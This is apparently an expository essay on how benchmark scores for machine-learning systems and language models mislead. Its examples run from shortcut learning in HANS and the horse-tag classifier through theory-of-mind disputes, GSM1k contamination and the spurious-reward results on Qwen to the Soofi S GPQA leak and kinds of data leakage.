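McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems trained on MultiNLI answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, so they wrote sentences on which this shortcut would fail. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", the shortcut gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fitted the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it.

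Their test is called HANS, an acronym that recalls the horse. They ran it on BERT and three older systems, all of which did well on MultiNLI's own test (BERT got 84 per cent). On HANS, the systems nearly always answered "entailment". They scored almost perfectly where that was correct and mostly below 10 per cent where it was not. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. When the hypothesis swapped who did what to whom, BERT got none right.

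Critics of such tests object that people also stumble over altered problems, so a lower score may only mean that the new version is harder. Some HANS sentences are tricky. In an earlier experiment, people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave a sample of HANS to three linguists and 95 crowd workers. The linguists got 97 per cent right and the crowd workers 76 per cent, whereas crowd workers in another study had scored 92 per cent on MultiNLI. HANS is harder for people too, so a drop in BERT's total score would have proved little.

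The pattern of errors answers the objection. The crowd workers were right 75 per cent of the time where the shortcut works and 77 per cent where it fails, so they found both kinds of question about equally hard. Nearly all the systems' errors were of the kind that the shortcut predicts. The same control would suit most altered tests. Researchers give people the same items as the system and check whether their errors follow the same pattern.

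McCoy and colleagues also retrained the systems with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS, about 8 per cent of the size of the original training set. BERT then did very well, which suggests that the training data was mainly at fault. But when they left some sentence types out of the extra examples, BERT misjudged every passive sentence that does entail its hypothesis, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the passive sentences that do not.

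### The horse detector

With images, researchers can also try to see which parts of the input a system relies on. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this for classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs of everyday things. Their method works backwards through the classifier and divides its output among the pixels, so that

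R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

where f(x) is the classifier's score for "horse" on image x, and each R is one pixel's share of it. Coloured in, the shares make a map of what counted towards the answer.

For one classifier, of a type that predates modern neural networks, the map of a horse picture was brightest in the lower left corner, on a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag, the classifier no longer labelled the picture as a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled that picture as a horse. The contest's organisers and participants had missed the tag for many years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

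The test scores had given little warning. On horses the classifier scored 80.5 for average precision, and a neural network that relied on the horse and rider scored 81.6. The near tie might have made someone curious, since the network was far better overall and led by 80.8 to 45.9 on birds, but the two were also level on chairs and sofas, where nobody reported a tag. Most horse pictures had no tag, so the tag cannot explain the classifier's whole score on horses. The classifier also used hurdles and other signs of a riding competition.

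*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that another neural network, trained on the same collection, did use the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues' own network used a different shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the strips of plain blue that the software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. People looking through the maps had missed this, and it was found only when a program sorted the maps into groups. A map can only suggest that a system uses a shortcut, and someone has to change the picture to confirm it.

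Lapuschkin and colleagues had trained both classifiers themselves, as examples of standard methods, so there was no developer with a claim to withdraw.

### The tanks

A much more famous story has the same moral. An army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies every photograph correctly, even those held back from training, but does no better than chance on a new set. Then somebody notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

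Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to the early 1990s. He and several others searched for an original report for more than five years without finding one. The versions disagree on most details, including the decade, the army, and whether the tanks were Soviet, American or made of plywood. One version by Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of the "first-step fallacy", has the tanks in sunshine, while many others have them under cloud. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed the way the film was developed. Dreyfus and his brother called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but the version in Dreyfus's book of the same year omits the word.

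The story most likely began with a question from the audience. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk he had heard about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had stood up and suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked. Branwen thinks the talk was about a real project of the early 1960s, whose leader, Laveen Kanal, later wrote that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. The project's engineers had also planned a processing step that removes overall brightness from the pictures, so if Branwen has the right project, differences in weather would have been unlikely to mislead the system.

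That link is a guess, and a missing source does not prove that nothing like this happened, especially where reports were secret. But people tell the story to warn against careless use of evidence, and with no named developers, data or date, it is not evidence of anything. Similarly, Lapuschkin and colleagues list a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background among examples of systems that learned an artifact. They don't mention that its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice, as Branwen points out.

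### What Sam believes

By 2023 researchers were applying altered tests to language models. The best-known dispute was about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, know and want. Psychologists test it in children with stories about someone who has a false belief. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, but she reads the label. A child who understands that Sam can be wrong will say she expects chocolate.

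In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 40 such tasks to several models. One version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent and the next 70 per cent. GPT-3.5 solved 93 per cent, the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). Kosinski argued that we must either accept that the models have theory of mind or doubt the tests that psychologists had used for decades.

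The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that Sam no longer had any reason to expect chocolate:

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability that Sam believes "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
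| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman also corrected a mistake of his own. He had first reported that GPT-3.5 failed a second question about the transparent bag, on what Sam would love to eat. It failed only because he had typed two spaces before one of the sentences. With one space, it favoured the correct answer, popcorn. The correction weakened his case slightly, but an answer that depends on an extra space also gives some reason to doubt the model.

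Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets a hundred sums like 5 × 5 right and fails completely on 213 × 261, he wrote, nobody should credit it with 99 per cent success at multiplication. The comparison is good, but it also shows a weakness in the argument, because many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Ullman based his stories on earlier research showing that young children understand what other people can see and whom they trust.

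*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a reply, apparently Kosinski's, pointing out that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. The eight altered stories are enough to show that GPT-3.5 could answer the original correctly without keeping track of what Sam knew, though they are too few to estimate how often a model fails.

Kosinski accepted that critics had found shortcomings, and rebuilt the test. In the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each task has eight stories. Four are the false-belief story and three controls in which the character is right, for example because Sam has looked inside the bag or heard from a cousin what it contains. The other four repeat these with the contents and label swapped. A model must answer two prompts about each story and get all 16 right to solve the task. Someone choosing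 blindly between two words would solve a task once in 65,536 attempts. GPT-3.5 now solved 20 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds.

GPT-3.5's fall from 93 to 20 per cent looks dramatic, but the new rule is much stricter. If a model got each prompt right 93 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would solve

0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.31

or 31 per cent of the tasks. Mistakes probably cluster in the harder stories, in which case the rule explains less of the fall and the new controls explain more. Kosinski reports that the revisions lowered the scores but left his conclusions unchanged.

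When the story was changed so that the cousin told Sam about the popcorn, GPT-4 gave the right answer in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 attempts. This change was close to one of Ullman's, but GPT-4 cannot have learned the answer from the published dispute, because its training data ended in 2021. Kosinski's controls for the popcorn story did not include a transparent bag, however. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a 2025 letter responding to his published paper, Pang, Pang and colleagues asked for that test and suggested that a model which still inferred a false belief would probably have been explicitly trained on such tasks.

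Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story one step at a time to find out which inference the models were missing. Their results suggest another explanation, that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. If so, the models had trouble with common sense about containers, and may have handled beliefs correctly once they knew what Sam could see. One could reply that knowing what others can see is part of theory of mind. Either way, changing the story in small steps is a useful second control because it can separate the ability being tested from whatever else an alteration requires.

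The scores in this dispute are now out of date. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review from July 2026, cites GPT-4's successes alongside GPT-3.5's failures, though these are two different models. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026), Street, Siy and colleagues used a new test they had written with nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes a third one knows. GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on the most deeply nested questions. The paper appeared in January 2026, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so even this result is little evidence about the models of 2026, except that they had a high starting point.

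### Sums with new numbers

Mathematics problems are easier to alter than stories because the right answer to the new version is always clear. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates whose names and numbers they could change. Like newly written test sets, templates produce questions that a model cannot have memorised word for word. In another version, the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. The models of the time did worse when the numbers changed, and worse still when the irrelevant remark was added.

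Suppose a baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, and five of the afternoon rolls are a bit small. How many rolls did she make? A system that answers 65 has subtracted the small ones for no reason. That is a mistake, but pupils might make it too, since they learn to expect every number in a school problem to matter. New numbers can also make a problem harder if they have more digits. (A dispute in 2025 over another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, also turned partly on what harder versions of a puzzle measure.)

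The controls are simple. Researchers can choose new numbers of the same size as the originals, and compare the irrelevant remark with an equally long one that contains no number. They can also give both versions to pupils. If the model's score falls from 90 to 60 per cent and the pupils' score falls from 90 to 62, the remark has made the problem harder for both. If the pupils' score falls only to 88, the model has a weakness that its original score did not show.

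The models of 2026 are far better at mathematics than those of 2024, so the *GSM-Symbolic* results do not establish a limit on what language models can do. But a model that solves harder problems may still be misled by an irrelevant number in an easy one. Checking this requires running the altered problems on the new model, which takes very little work once the templates exist.

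## Fresh and sealed test sets

Altering old questions or writing new ones can show whether a system handles only the questions its developers tested it on. A fresh test uses questions written after the developers trained the system. A sealed test is held out and kept hidden from the developers. Sealed tests became routine in speech recognition in the 1980s, after both that field and machine translation had lost their American funding.

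### From Georgetown to the common task

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes a small experiment with 250 words and six grammar rules. Hutchins also records that the next day's *New York Times* said it was believed to be "the first successful use of a machine to translate meaningful texts", and that the *New York Herald Tribune* marvelled that each translation took less than ten seconds.

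The computer could only translate sentences made from its 250 words, and the team had chosen the sentences in advance, so the reporters could not tell how it would do with a sentence from that morning's *Pravda*. The team does not seem to have hidden how small the system was, since the *Herald Tribune* mentioned the 250-word vocabulary. Even so, some participants said that machine translation would be solved within three to five years, according to the website History of Information. That forecast was wrong, and if there was also an overclaim, it was the suggestion that a few dozen chosen sentences showed that the computer could translate Russian.

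Twelve years later, a committee called ALPAC, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, reported to the US National Academy of Sciences on what the money spent since then had achieved. It found that machine translation was not very good, and recommended spending on realistic, fairly short-range goals. Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, recalls that funders inferred a harsher verdict than the report stated, and that American funding for machine translation fell to zero for more than 20 years.

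Pierce was much ruder about speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter he published under his own name in 1969. He complained that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." He accused the field of attracting money with glamour and deceit, but he thought researchers were deceiving themselves too, because these "blind the takers of funds as much as they blind the givers". His evidence was his own impression of the field.

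DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded one more attempt at speech understanding from 1972 to 1975 and regarded it as a failure. Then, by Liberman's account, there was no American research funding for speech recognition or machine translation until 1986. The man who revived it was Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency. In 1985 he designed a programme meant to answer Pierce's complaints, in which a neutral body, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), would score everybody's system. The arrangement became known as the common task method:

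1. The organisers consult researchers, then publish an exact definition of the task and a plan for scoring it.
2. The standards bureau writes the scoring software and publishes that too.
3. Every team gets the same training data and the same practice test.
4. The bureau withholds the final test until the day of the evaluation.
5. When the results come out, each team explains its methods to the sponsor and to the other teams.

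The first of these speech tests took place in March 1987, according to documents kept by the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which distributes shared language data. Sceptics who agreed with Pierce objected that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. Many researchers felt they were back in first grade, being told what to do and tested over and over. But because the scoring software was public, people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Liberman compares two conferences to show how far the habit spread. None of the 34 presentations on applied language processing at the 1983 conference used a published dataset or a formal measure of success, while all 274 papers at a similar conference in 2010 used both.

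Liberman thinks this change of culture probably did more for language technology than faster computers or better statistical methods. But he founded the LDC, so he has a stake in the claim, and he has no comparable field without common tests to check it against. Computers and digital text also improved enormously over the same decades. His claim that the method protected funders and researchers from the mistake of 1954 is easier to accept, because a team facing a withheld test can't choose its own sentences.

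### How reusing a test inflates a score

The hourly self-tests cause trouble if a team reports the score it got on them. Suppose a team builds 20 variants of a system, and all of them would get exactly 70 per cent right in the long run. The team tries each variant on a test of 500 questions. By luck, some will score above 70 per cent and some below. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0205

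or 2.05 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best variant will therefore score about

70 + 1.87 × 2.05 ≈ 73.8 per cent

on this test, and 70 per cent on the next one. The team has told no lies and broken no rules. It kept the system that did best, as any sensible engineer would, and reported what that system scored.

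The inflation grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as the test gets longer:

| Variants tried | Inflation with 500 questions | Inflation with 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 200 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |

These figures are pessimistic because they assume that each variant's luck is independent. Variants of one system tend to get the same questions wrong, so a lucky choice of questions raises all their scores and leaves smaller chance differences for the team to select on. If the variants share three-quarters of the variance in their scores, the inflation halves to 1.9 points for 20 variants and 500 questions.

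The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much Baidu could have gained from its 200 submissions to ImageNet. With 100,000 photographs and an error rate near 4.6 per cent, the best of 200 equally good and independent entries would look about 0.18 percentage points better than it was. Baidu led Google by 0.22 points. Luck alone probably contributed less than 0.18, because many of the entries must have been nearly identical. But a team that uses each score to decide what to try next can gain more than one that just picks its best entry at the end.

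Developers can fix this by choosing among the variants on a practice test and then running only the winner, once, on a sealed test. DARPA's programme divided its data this way.

### New photographs for ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same public ImageNet photographs for years, and had tried far more than 20 variants. If this reuse had badly inflated the scores, the classifiers should have scored lower on new photographs. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting and labelling new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

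Accuracy on the new photographs was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on both tests. A classifier that led another by one point on the old photographs led it by slightly more than one point on the new ones. If developers had overfitted by tuning their systems to quirks of the old test, the later systems should have lost some of their advantage on the new photographs, but they lost none. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

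The test's difficulty depended on how its pictures were selected. Workers look at candidate pictures and select the ones that show, say, a bow tie. Pictures that most workers select are usually easier for a classifier too. When Recht and colleagues built another version of the test from the most frequently selected pictures, the drop in accuracy disappeared.

In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the original drop to the way Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets. Only a few workers judged each picture, so some pictures got a high selection rate by luck, and the new pictures that seemed as easy as the old ones were harder on average. Trusting the best of 20 scores is the same mistake. After correcting for it, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop they studied remained unexplained.

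Roelofs and colleagues looked for the effects of reuse more directly in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, splits each contest's test data in two. Entrants can submit repeatedly and see their score on one part, but the final ranking depends on the other, which stays sealed until the end. Both parts normally come from the same source, so one should not be harder than the other. Across more than a hundred Kaggle contests, they found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

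These results are reassuring, and they fit the arithmetic better than they seem to, because many of the tests were large, rival systems make similar mistakes, and luck hardly affects a ranking when the true differences are big. However, Kaggle's entrants know a sealed test is coming, so they have good reason not to chase the public score. A company that announces a result on a public benchmark faces no second test unless somebody else arranges one.

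Both studies also examined systems trained on a fixed set of examples, separate from the test. Language models are trained on text collected across the web, which may include the test, so for them a fresh test checks for contamination as well as reuse.

### GSM1k

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By June 2024 the best models were scoring over 95 per cent on it, and developers widely cited it as a measure of mathematical reasoning. Zhang, Da and colleagues checked these scores in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), using GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems. They work at Scale AI, a company that hires people to write and label data, and had people write every problem without help from a language model.

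After ImageNet, the obvious worry was that the new problems would be harder. Writers saw three GSM8k problems as examples and had to produce one that took the same number of steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Zhang and colleagues threw out those on which the two disagreed, which removed about a third of the 2,108 originals. They also discarded some problems so that the answers in both sets would be about equally large numbers. Then they ran three checks:

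- They showed people four old problems and one new one, and paid them for spotting the new one. People succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8k came out, which could not have seen it, did about equally well on both sets.

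The third check is particularly good because its control group is two language models known to be free of contamination. Both were weak at arithmetic, though, so they could not have revealed a difference on the harder problems.

The largest drop from the old test to the new one was 8 points. With tests of this size, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference between two scores near 70 per cent, so 8 points is far too many to be luck for one model picked in advance. It is a little less striking as the worst result among dozens of models. The pattern across families is better evidence:

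| Models | Score on new problems compared with old |
|---|---|
| Phi, Mistral | Lower for almost every version and size |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma, CodeLlama | Lower, but less consistently |
| Gemini, GPT, Claude, Mistral Large | About the same, and slightly higher for some Claude models |

Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues think the models' developers were mainly trying to raise their GSM8k scores.

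To test whether contamination was responsible, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test. A model usually assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. The models that assigned the test the highest probability tended to have the largest drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that memorization of the test explains some of the drop, but other causes may also contribute, such as training on many problems of the same type.

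Zhang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the leading models' scores hardly dropped. The developers may have been more careful to remove test questions from the training data, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers prefer the second explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one of them. A small drop does not show that a model's training data was clean, because a model that can solve 95 per cent of the problems unaided can gain at most 5 points from memory.

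Even the models with the largest drops solved most of the new problems that their old scores implied they could. A developer who reported 75 per cent when the true figure was 67, for example, had exaggerated an ability that the model did have.

### Qwen and the random rewards

Contests are a good source of test questions because they produce new, dated problems every year. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes a 2023 study in which GPT-4 easily solved programming-contest problems from before September 2021 but struggled with later ones. Dated problems later helped expose an odder fault in research on training models to reason.

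Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. The model attempts each problem several times, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In 2025 many researchers announced versions of this method that needed few or no known correct answers. They tested these versions mostly on Qwen2.5, a family of publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

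In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the rewards at random, using a coin toss to decide whether each attempt earned a 1. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, rose from 49.4 to 70.8 per cent on MATH-500, although random rewards should teach a model nothing about mathematics. Rewarding only wrong answers raised the score slightly more. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems drawn from a collection published in 2021.

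The gains were much smaller on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which its organisers wrote after the model's training data ended:

| What earned a reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 | +15.3 | Clearly the largest gain |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 | Between −0.4 and +4.5 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 | Between −0.4 and +4.5 |
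| Putting the answer in a box | +13.8 | +10.3 | Between −0.4 and +4.5 |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem counts for 3.3 points and the last column is imprecise. But the difference from the older problems is large, and Shao and colleagues published it themselves in their first version.

They also found that random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo, two other families of models, and sometimes made them worse. When they retested two of the new training methods, both worked well on Qwen but often failed on other models. Random rewards serve as a baseline that the earlier studies lacked. Without it, researchers who saw Qwen improve by 20 points sincerely credited their method, although random rewards would have worked about as well.

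Why the coin toss worked is still in dispute. Shao and colleagues' first explanation was that the training brought out a useful habit. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing a computer program, even though it has no means of running one. It did so in about 65 per cent of its answers before the training and in over 90 per cent afterwards, and before the training its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28.0 per cent without. These figures allow a check. If the model had simply used code more often, and been no better at it, its score would have risen from

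0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4 per cent

to

0.90 × 60.9 + 0.10 × 28.0 ≈ 57.6 per cent

That is a gain of about 8 of the 21 points. Even if every answer had used code, the gain would have been under 12, so more frequent use of code cannot explain all 21 points unless the training also made the answers with code more accurate.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model of similar size. It never did so on LiveMathBench, a set of problems released in May 2025. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, more than the 49.4 per cent that Shao and colleagues' untrained model got with the whole question, though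 the two teams prompted the model differently.

That comparison suggests that some of the reported gain came from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen does much worse when the question comes in the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement came from adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised the starting scores in several of these papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argued that a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model when it is shown a few worked examples, which requires no training.

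To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions, which no model can have memorised. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues say this rules out the rival explanation, that Qwen is simply good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training. That conclusion is too strong, because an expression with ten operations and an answer to eleven decimal places is very unlike a competition problem, and they also had to change the reward to give partial credit for close answers. Either difference could explain why random rewards did not reliably help. A better test would use new problems matched to MATH-500 in style and difficulty, as GSM1k was to GSM8k.

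The latest version of the original paper emphasises a quirk of the training method. Shao and colleagues revised it in February 2026, and *Spurious Rewards* now attributes the gains to "clipping", a rule that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of a word. Typically the new probability must stay between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. If the model gave a word a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push the probability both ways about equally. If it gave the word 0.85, the upper limit is

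1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02

which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit ever has any effect, so on balance the training pushes the word up. The model becomes more confident in whatever it already preferred.

Clipping is compatible with both of the other explanations, because it accounts for how noise can strengthen a habit, whether that habit is writing code or reciting a remembered solution. Wu and colleagues use it to explain the recitation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, cites other researchers who calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and who report gains on models outside the Qwen family. They think the strength of the starting model matters instead. The review describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts and settings. In one example from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a team trained on different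 problems from Shao and colleagues, cut answers off at a quarter of the model's usual length, and changed the model a fifth as fast.

A newer experiment, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), supports the idea that the training makes existing abilities easier to use. Researchers trained a version of OLMo with random rewards on "questions" made of random text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The model had no real question to recognise, so the instruction itself must have prompted some relevant behaviour for the training to reinforce.

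Whoever is right, a higher score on MATH-500 was poor evidence that a new method had taught Qwen2.5-Math to reason, because the model could reproduce more than half of the test from memory.

### Do sealed tests last longer?

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score about the same, so it can no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for language models and found that 29 had a high or very high degree of saturation. They expected sealed benchmarks to saturate more slowly than public ones, but found no meaningful difference, and they warn designers not to rely on secrecy alone.

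Their measure compares the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the uncertainty in the scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, SE is the standard error of their difference, and S runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the models are indistinguishable. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent, and S was 0.92, or "very high".

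The finding about secrecy is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to tell whether sealing a benchmark helps prevent saturation. Suppose sealing cut a benchmark's chance of saturation from a half to a quarter. We would then expect one of the four to be saturated instead of two. But even if sealing had no effect, one or none of the four would be saturated almost a third of the time.

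The measure is also somewhat arbitrary. Akhtar and colleagues did not want very long tests to dominate, so they calculated the standard error as if a test of 500 questions had only √500, or about 22. With the usual formula, S for MATH-500 would be about 0.14, which they would class as "low", although the top five models all get nearly everything right. They report that the order of the benchmarks changes little under the usual formula, but only 18 per cent of them stay in the same class. Their formula also gives longer tests a lower S for the same gap between models, so their finding that longer tests saturate less is partly a result of the formula. Their other main factor, age, had a modest effect that was not statistically significant on its own. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those over five years old.

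Even a firm finding that private tests saturate as much as public ones would not show that sealing fails, because saturation is a different problem from inflated scores. If models truly learn to do what a sealed test measures, they will all score near the top, and those scores will be accurate. A contaminated public test, meanwhile, can go on separating models for years by how much of it each has memorised. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation may mean a task is solved. Their result is a reason to replace tests regularly, but not to publish the answers.

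Regularly replacing questions does not guarantee that a test will separate the best models, either. LiveBench updates its questions to prevent contamination, yet its saturation score of 0.99 was among the highest, with the best models scoring only about 79 per cent. The models may have been equally good, the test may have been too noisy to rank them, or the remaining questions may have been flawed.

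Sealing a test makes errors in its answer key harder to find, because outsiders cannot see the key. A test is also hard to keep sealed. To test a model that runs only on its maker's computers, Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k questions to the company. They thought companies do not usually train on such requests, but they held back some extra problems in case one did. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95 per cent, because they expected school arithmetic to be too easy to matter by then.

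## Tracing leaks between training data and test

People can check for leaks without writing a new test, by searching the training data for the old one or looking for signs that the model has already seen it. Outsiders found a fault this way in Soofi S, a German language model, shortly after its release in July 2026. They could do so because the developers had published the training data.

### A test labelled "train"

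The German economics ministry paid for the language model Soofi S, and researchers from universities, institutes and companies built it. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) call it, in both languages, the strongest fully open model in their comparison. The first version of their report also included scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions that Epoch AI used to check developers' figures.

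The fault was in QA-base, a part of the training data made of reworded questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Using such questions can be legitimate, because many benchmarks set aside one part, or split, for training. The team's software selected the splits labelled "train". But GPQA has no training split; its makers published all the questions as a single set, and Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, labels such a set "train" by default. The software therefore took the entire test, and Soofi S trained on reworded copies of it in English and machine-translated German.

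The team had tracked the model's benchmark scores during this phase of training and noticed nothing odd. The GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 per cent, or 22 more right answers out of 198. It climbed gradually, without a jump when the leaked questions entered training. Over the same period, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 points, and the score on a set of science and mathematics questions rose by 9.0 points.

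The team also corrected a fault that lowered scores. A setting in its scoring software cut off long mathematical solutions before they reached an answer, so Soofi S got 9.8 per cent on a test where it later got 79.4. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, observe that researchers look for a mistake when their model does badly but tend to believe a good result. If they are right, published scores will be too high on average even when mistakes are equally likely to raise or lower them, because developers will correct more of the mistakes that lower them.

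Droste and colleagues confirmed the leak and took responsibility for not checking the label. They searched the rest of QA-base and found that three other benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks) had leaked the same way, though they had not reported scores on any of them. They withdrew the GPQA scores and a group of results that included them, recalculated the averages for every model, and released a corrected dataset. The model's rankings did not change, so the main claim still held. They did not estimate how much of the 11-point gain on GPQA Diamond came from the leak.

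The software now checks each split against a list based on the benchmark's original release, which should prevent a repeat. The team will also search its training data for strings of words that appear in its tests. That search would probably have missed most of this leak, because rewording and translation break up such strings.

### Eight kinds of leakage

Soofi S is a recent example of an old problem. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the leaks they found in scientific papers into eight kinds. The examples here are invented and involve a program that uses hospital records to predict who will develop diabetes.

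| Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test | The team tests the program on the patients it trained on |
| Preparing training and test data together | The team copies the rare diabetic cases to balance the data, then splits it, so that copies of one patient land on both sides |
| Choosing clues with the test data included | The team picks the 20 blood markers that best match the diagnoses of all patients |
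| Duplicates | Two hospitals submitted the same record |
| Illegitimate clues | The records list insulin prescriptions |
| Testing on the past | The program trains on records from 2020 and predicts diagnoses from 2015 |
| Related cases | One patient's first visit is in the training data and the second is in the test |
| Unrepresentative test | The team leaves out borderline patients |

The third kind of leak is easy to underestimate. Among 10,000 blood markers that have nothing to do with diabetes, some will closely match the diagnoses of 50 patients by luck. If the team picks those markers before setting aside ten of the patients for the test, they will match those ten diagnoses too.

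Counting unrepresentative tests as leakage hardly affects the total of 648 affected studies, because only one entry in Princeton University's list, covering three ecology studies, is included for this problem alone. Many of the other errors are elementary. For example, a review of 15 studies on family relations found that none had a separate test set.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan examined one field in detail. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning methods predicted the outbreak of civil war far better than logistic regression, a much older method that gives each factor a weight and adds them up. The usual measure in this field is

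AUC = P(a case with war gets a higher risk score than a case without)

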